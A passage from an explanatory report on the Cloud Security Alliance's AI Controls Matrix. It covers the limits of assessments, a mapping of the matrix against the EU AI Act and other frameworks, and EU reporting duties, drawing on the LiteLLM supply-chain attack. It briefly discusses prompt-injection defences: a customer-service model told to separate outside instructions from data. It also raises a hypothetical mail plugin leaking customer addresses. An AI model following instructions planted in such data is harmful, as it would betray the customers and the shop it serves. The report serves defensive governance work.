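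Control A&A-02 of the matrix requires an independent assessment at least once a year. A company that has only assessed itself by questionnaire can appear in the registry at Level 1, but it should answer "no" to the question about that control.

An outside audit is stronger evidence, but it can miss a brief lapse. In October, LiteLLM relaxed its release rule only days before the attack. If a safeguard is off for three days a year, an auditor who checks the settings on one random day has a 0.8% chance of noticing. Records of past changes improve her chances, but only after the fact, and the attacker in the LiteLLM case deleted the pipeline's logs.

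LiteLLM also shows how a truthful answer can mislead. On 20 October, the project could correctly have declared that it signed its images and isolated its builds, but the next day its pipeline signed malware.

For some controls, an assessor can confirm that a measure is in place but not that it works. AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let a model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. The guidelines mention, for example, placing border strings around outside text. An assessor can check whether the shop marks a customer's email this way, but she can't confirm that the model will never follow an instruction in it.

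Evidence that companies using the AICM suffer fewer incidents would matter more than any of this, but neither Bregkou's announcement nor Resilient Cyber's review provides it. Bregkou measures how far the matrix overlaps with other frameworks, which doesn't show whether using it reduces incidents.

If 5% of similar companies have a serious AI incident each year and the matrix halves that to 2.5%, a useful comparison would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers would also have to correct for two opposing biases. Companies that volunteer to answer 320 questions probably cared more about security beforehand, which makes the matrix look better than it is, while good logging helps them notice more incidents, which makes it look worse.

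More data may come from an annex that builds on the AICM. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the CSA plans pilot assessments for the first half of 2027, then public registry entries and benchmarking in the second half. The entries will show which controls companies have, but someone will still have to match them with incidents.

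### The mapping to the EU AI Act

Bregkou reports how the 247 controls compare with several other frameworks:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

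A gap here means that the AICM goes further than the other framework. The 85 full gaps are AICM controls with no counterpart in the AI Act, including many on data centres and encryption keys. Bregkou explains that the Act focuses on matters like transparency and human oversight and does not prescribe infrastructure security.

The figures therefore don't measure how much of the Act a company fulfils by adopting the matrix. The mapping lists the matching law for each control, so all 50 controls without a gap could correspond to the same few articles. To find out what is missing, the shop's lawyer would have to look for a control that matches each duty in the Act.

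Bregkou's overall ratings also need careful reading. Bregkou rates alignment as "High" for AIUC-1 and only "Moderate" for the AI Act, although AIUC-1 has more full gaps, because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of its 104 gaps to other security standards. The other seven include secure model formats and the service bill of materials, so according to Bregkou, the second-quarter 2026 version of the AIUC-1 certification does not cover two of the supply-chain controls described above.

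### Legal duties and their dates

Resilient Cyber noted in its review of version 1.0 that no regulatory framework required the AICM. The law does impose some duties for the same failures, but they apply to different parties and start on different dates:

| Law | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Report leaks of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | May 2018 |
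| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Protect the model and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected hardware | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | The same manufacturers | Design securely, fix vulnerabilities, keep a bill of materials | 11 December 2027 |
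| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe incidents, including those that put malicious code into a product.

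The October attack on LiteLLM came 40 days after this duty took effect and seems to match that description. The company behind LiteLLM had to report the attack only if the company counts as a manufacturer, since the Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The shop only uses the gateway, so the Act did not require it to report anything. The Act also usually doesn't cover a hosted model that isn't part of a product.

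From December 2027, manufacturers must keep a bill of materials that covers at least the top level of dependencies. That minimum would miss cases like the one in March, when people received LiteLLM because another package depended on it.

Article 15 of the AI Act corresponds most closely to the three threat categories. It requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults, for example through backup plans, and to resist attacks such as poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they were postponed, with effect from 27 July 2026. They now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval,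 such as medical devices.

The kettle shop's assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, so Article 15 won't apply to it on either date. The GDPR duty is the only one in the table that clearly binds the shop today. It would apply, for example, if the mail plugin sent customers' addresses to a stranger. A refund to the wrong person triggers none of the duties unless it also exposes personal data.

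For most other failures, the shop depends on its contracts, and the AICM can supply some of the wording. Under control SEF-08, providers must report material breaches, including those in their supply chain, as contracts and laws require. The control sets no deadline, so the shop has to write one into each contract. Otherwise, a supplier may say nothing for days, as Salesloft did about its stolen tokens.
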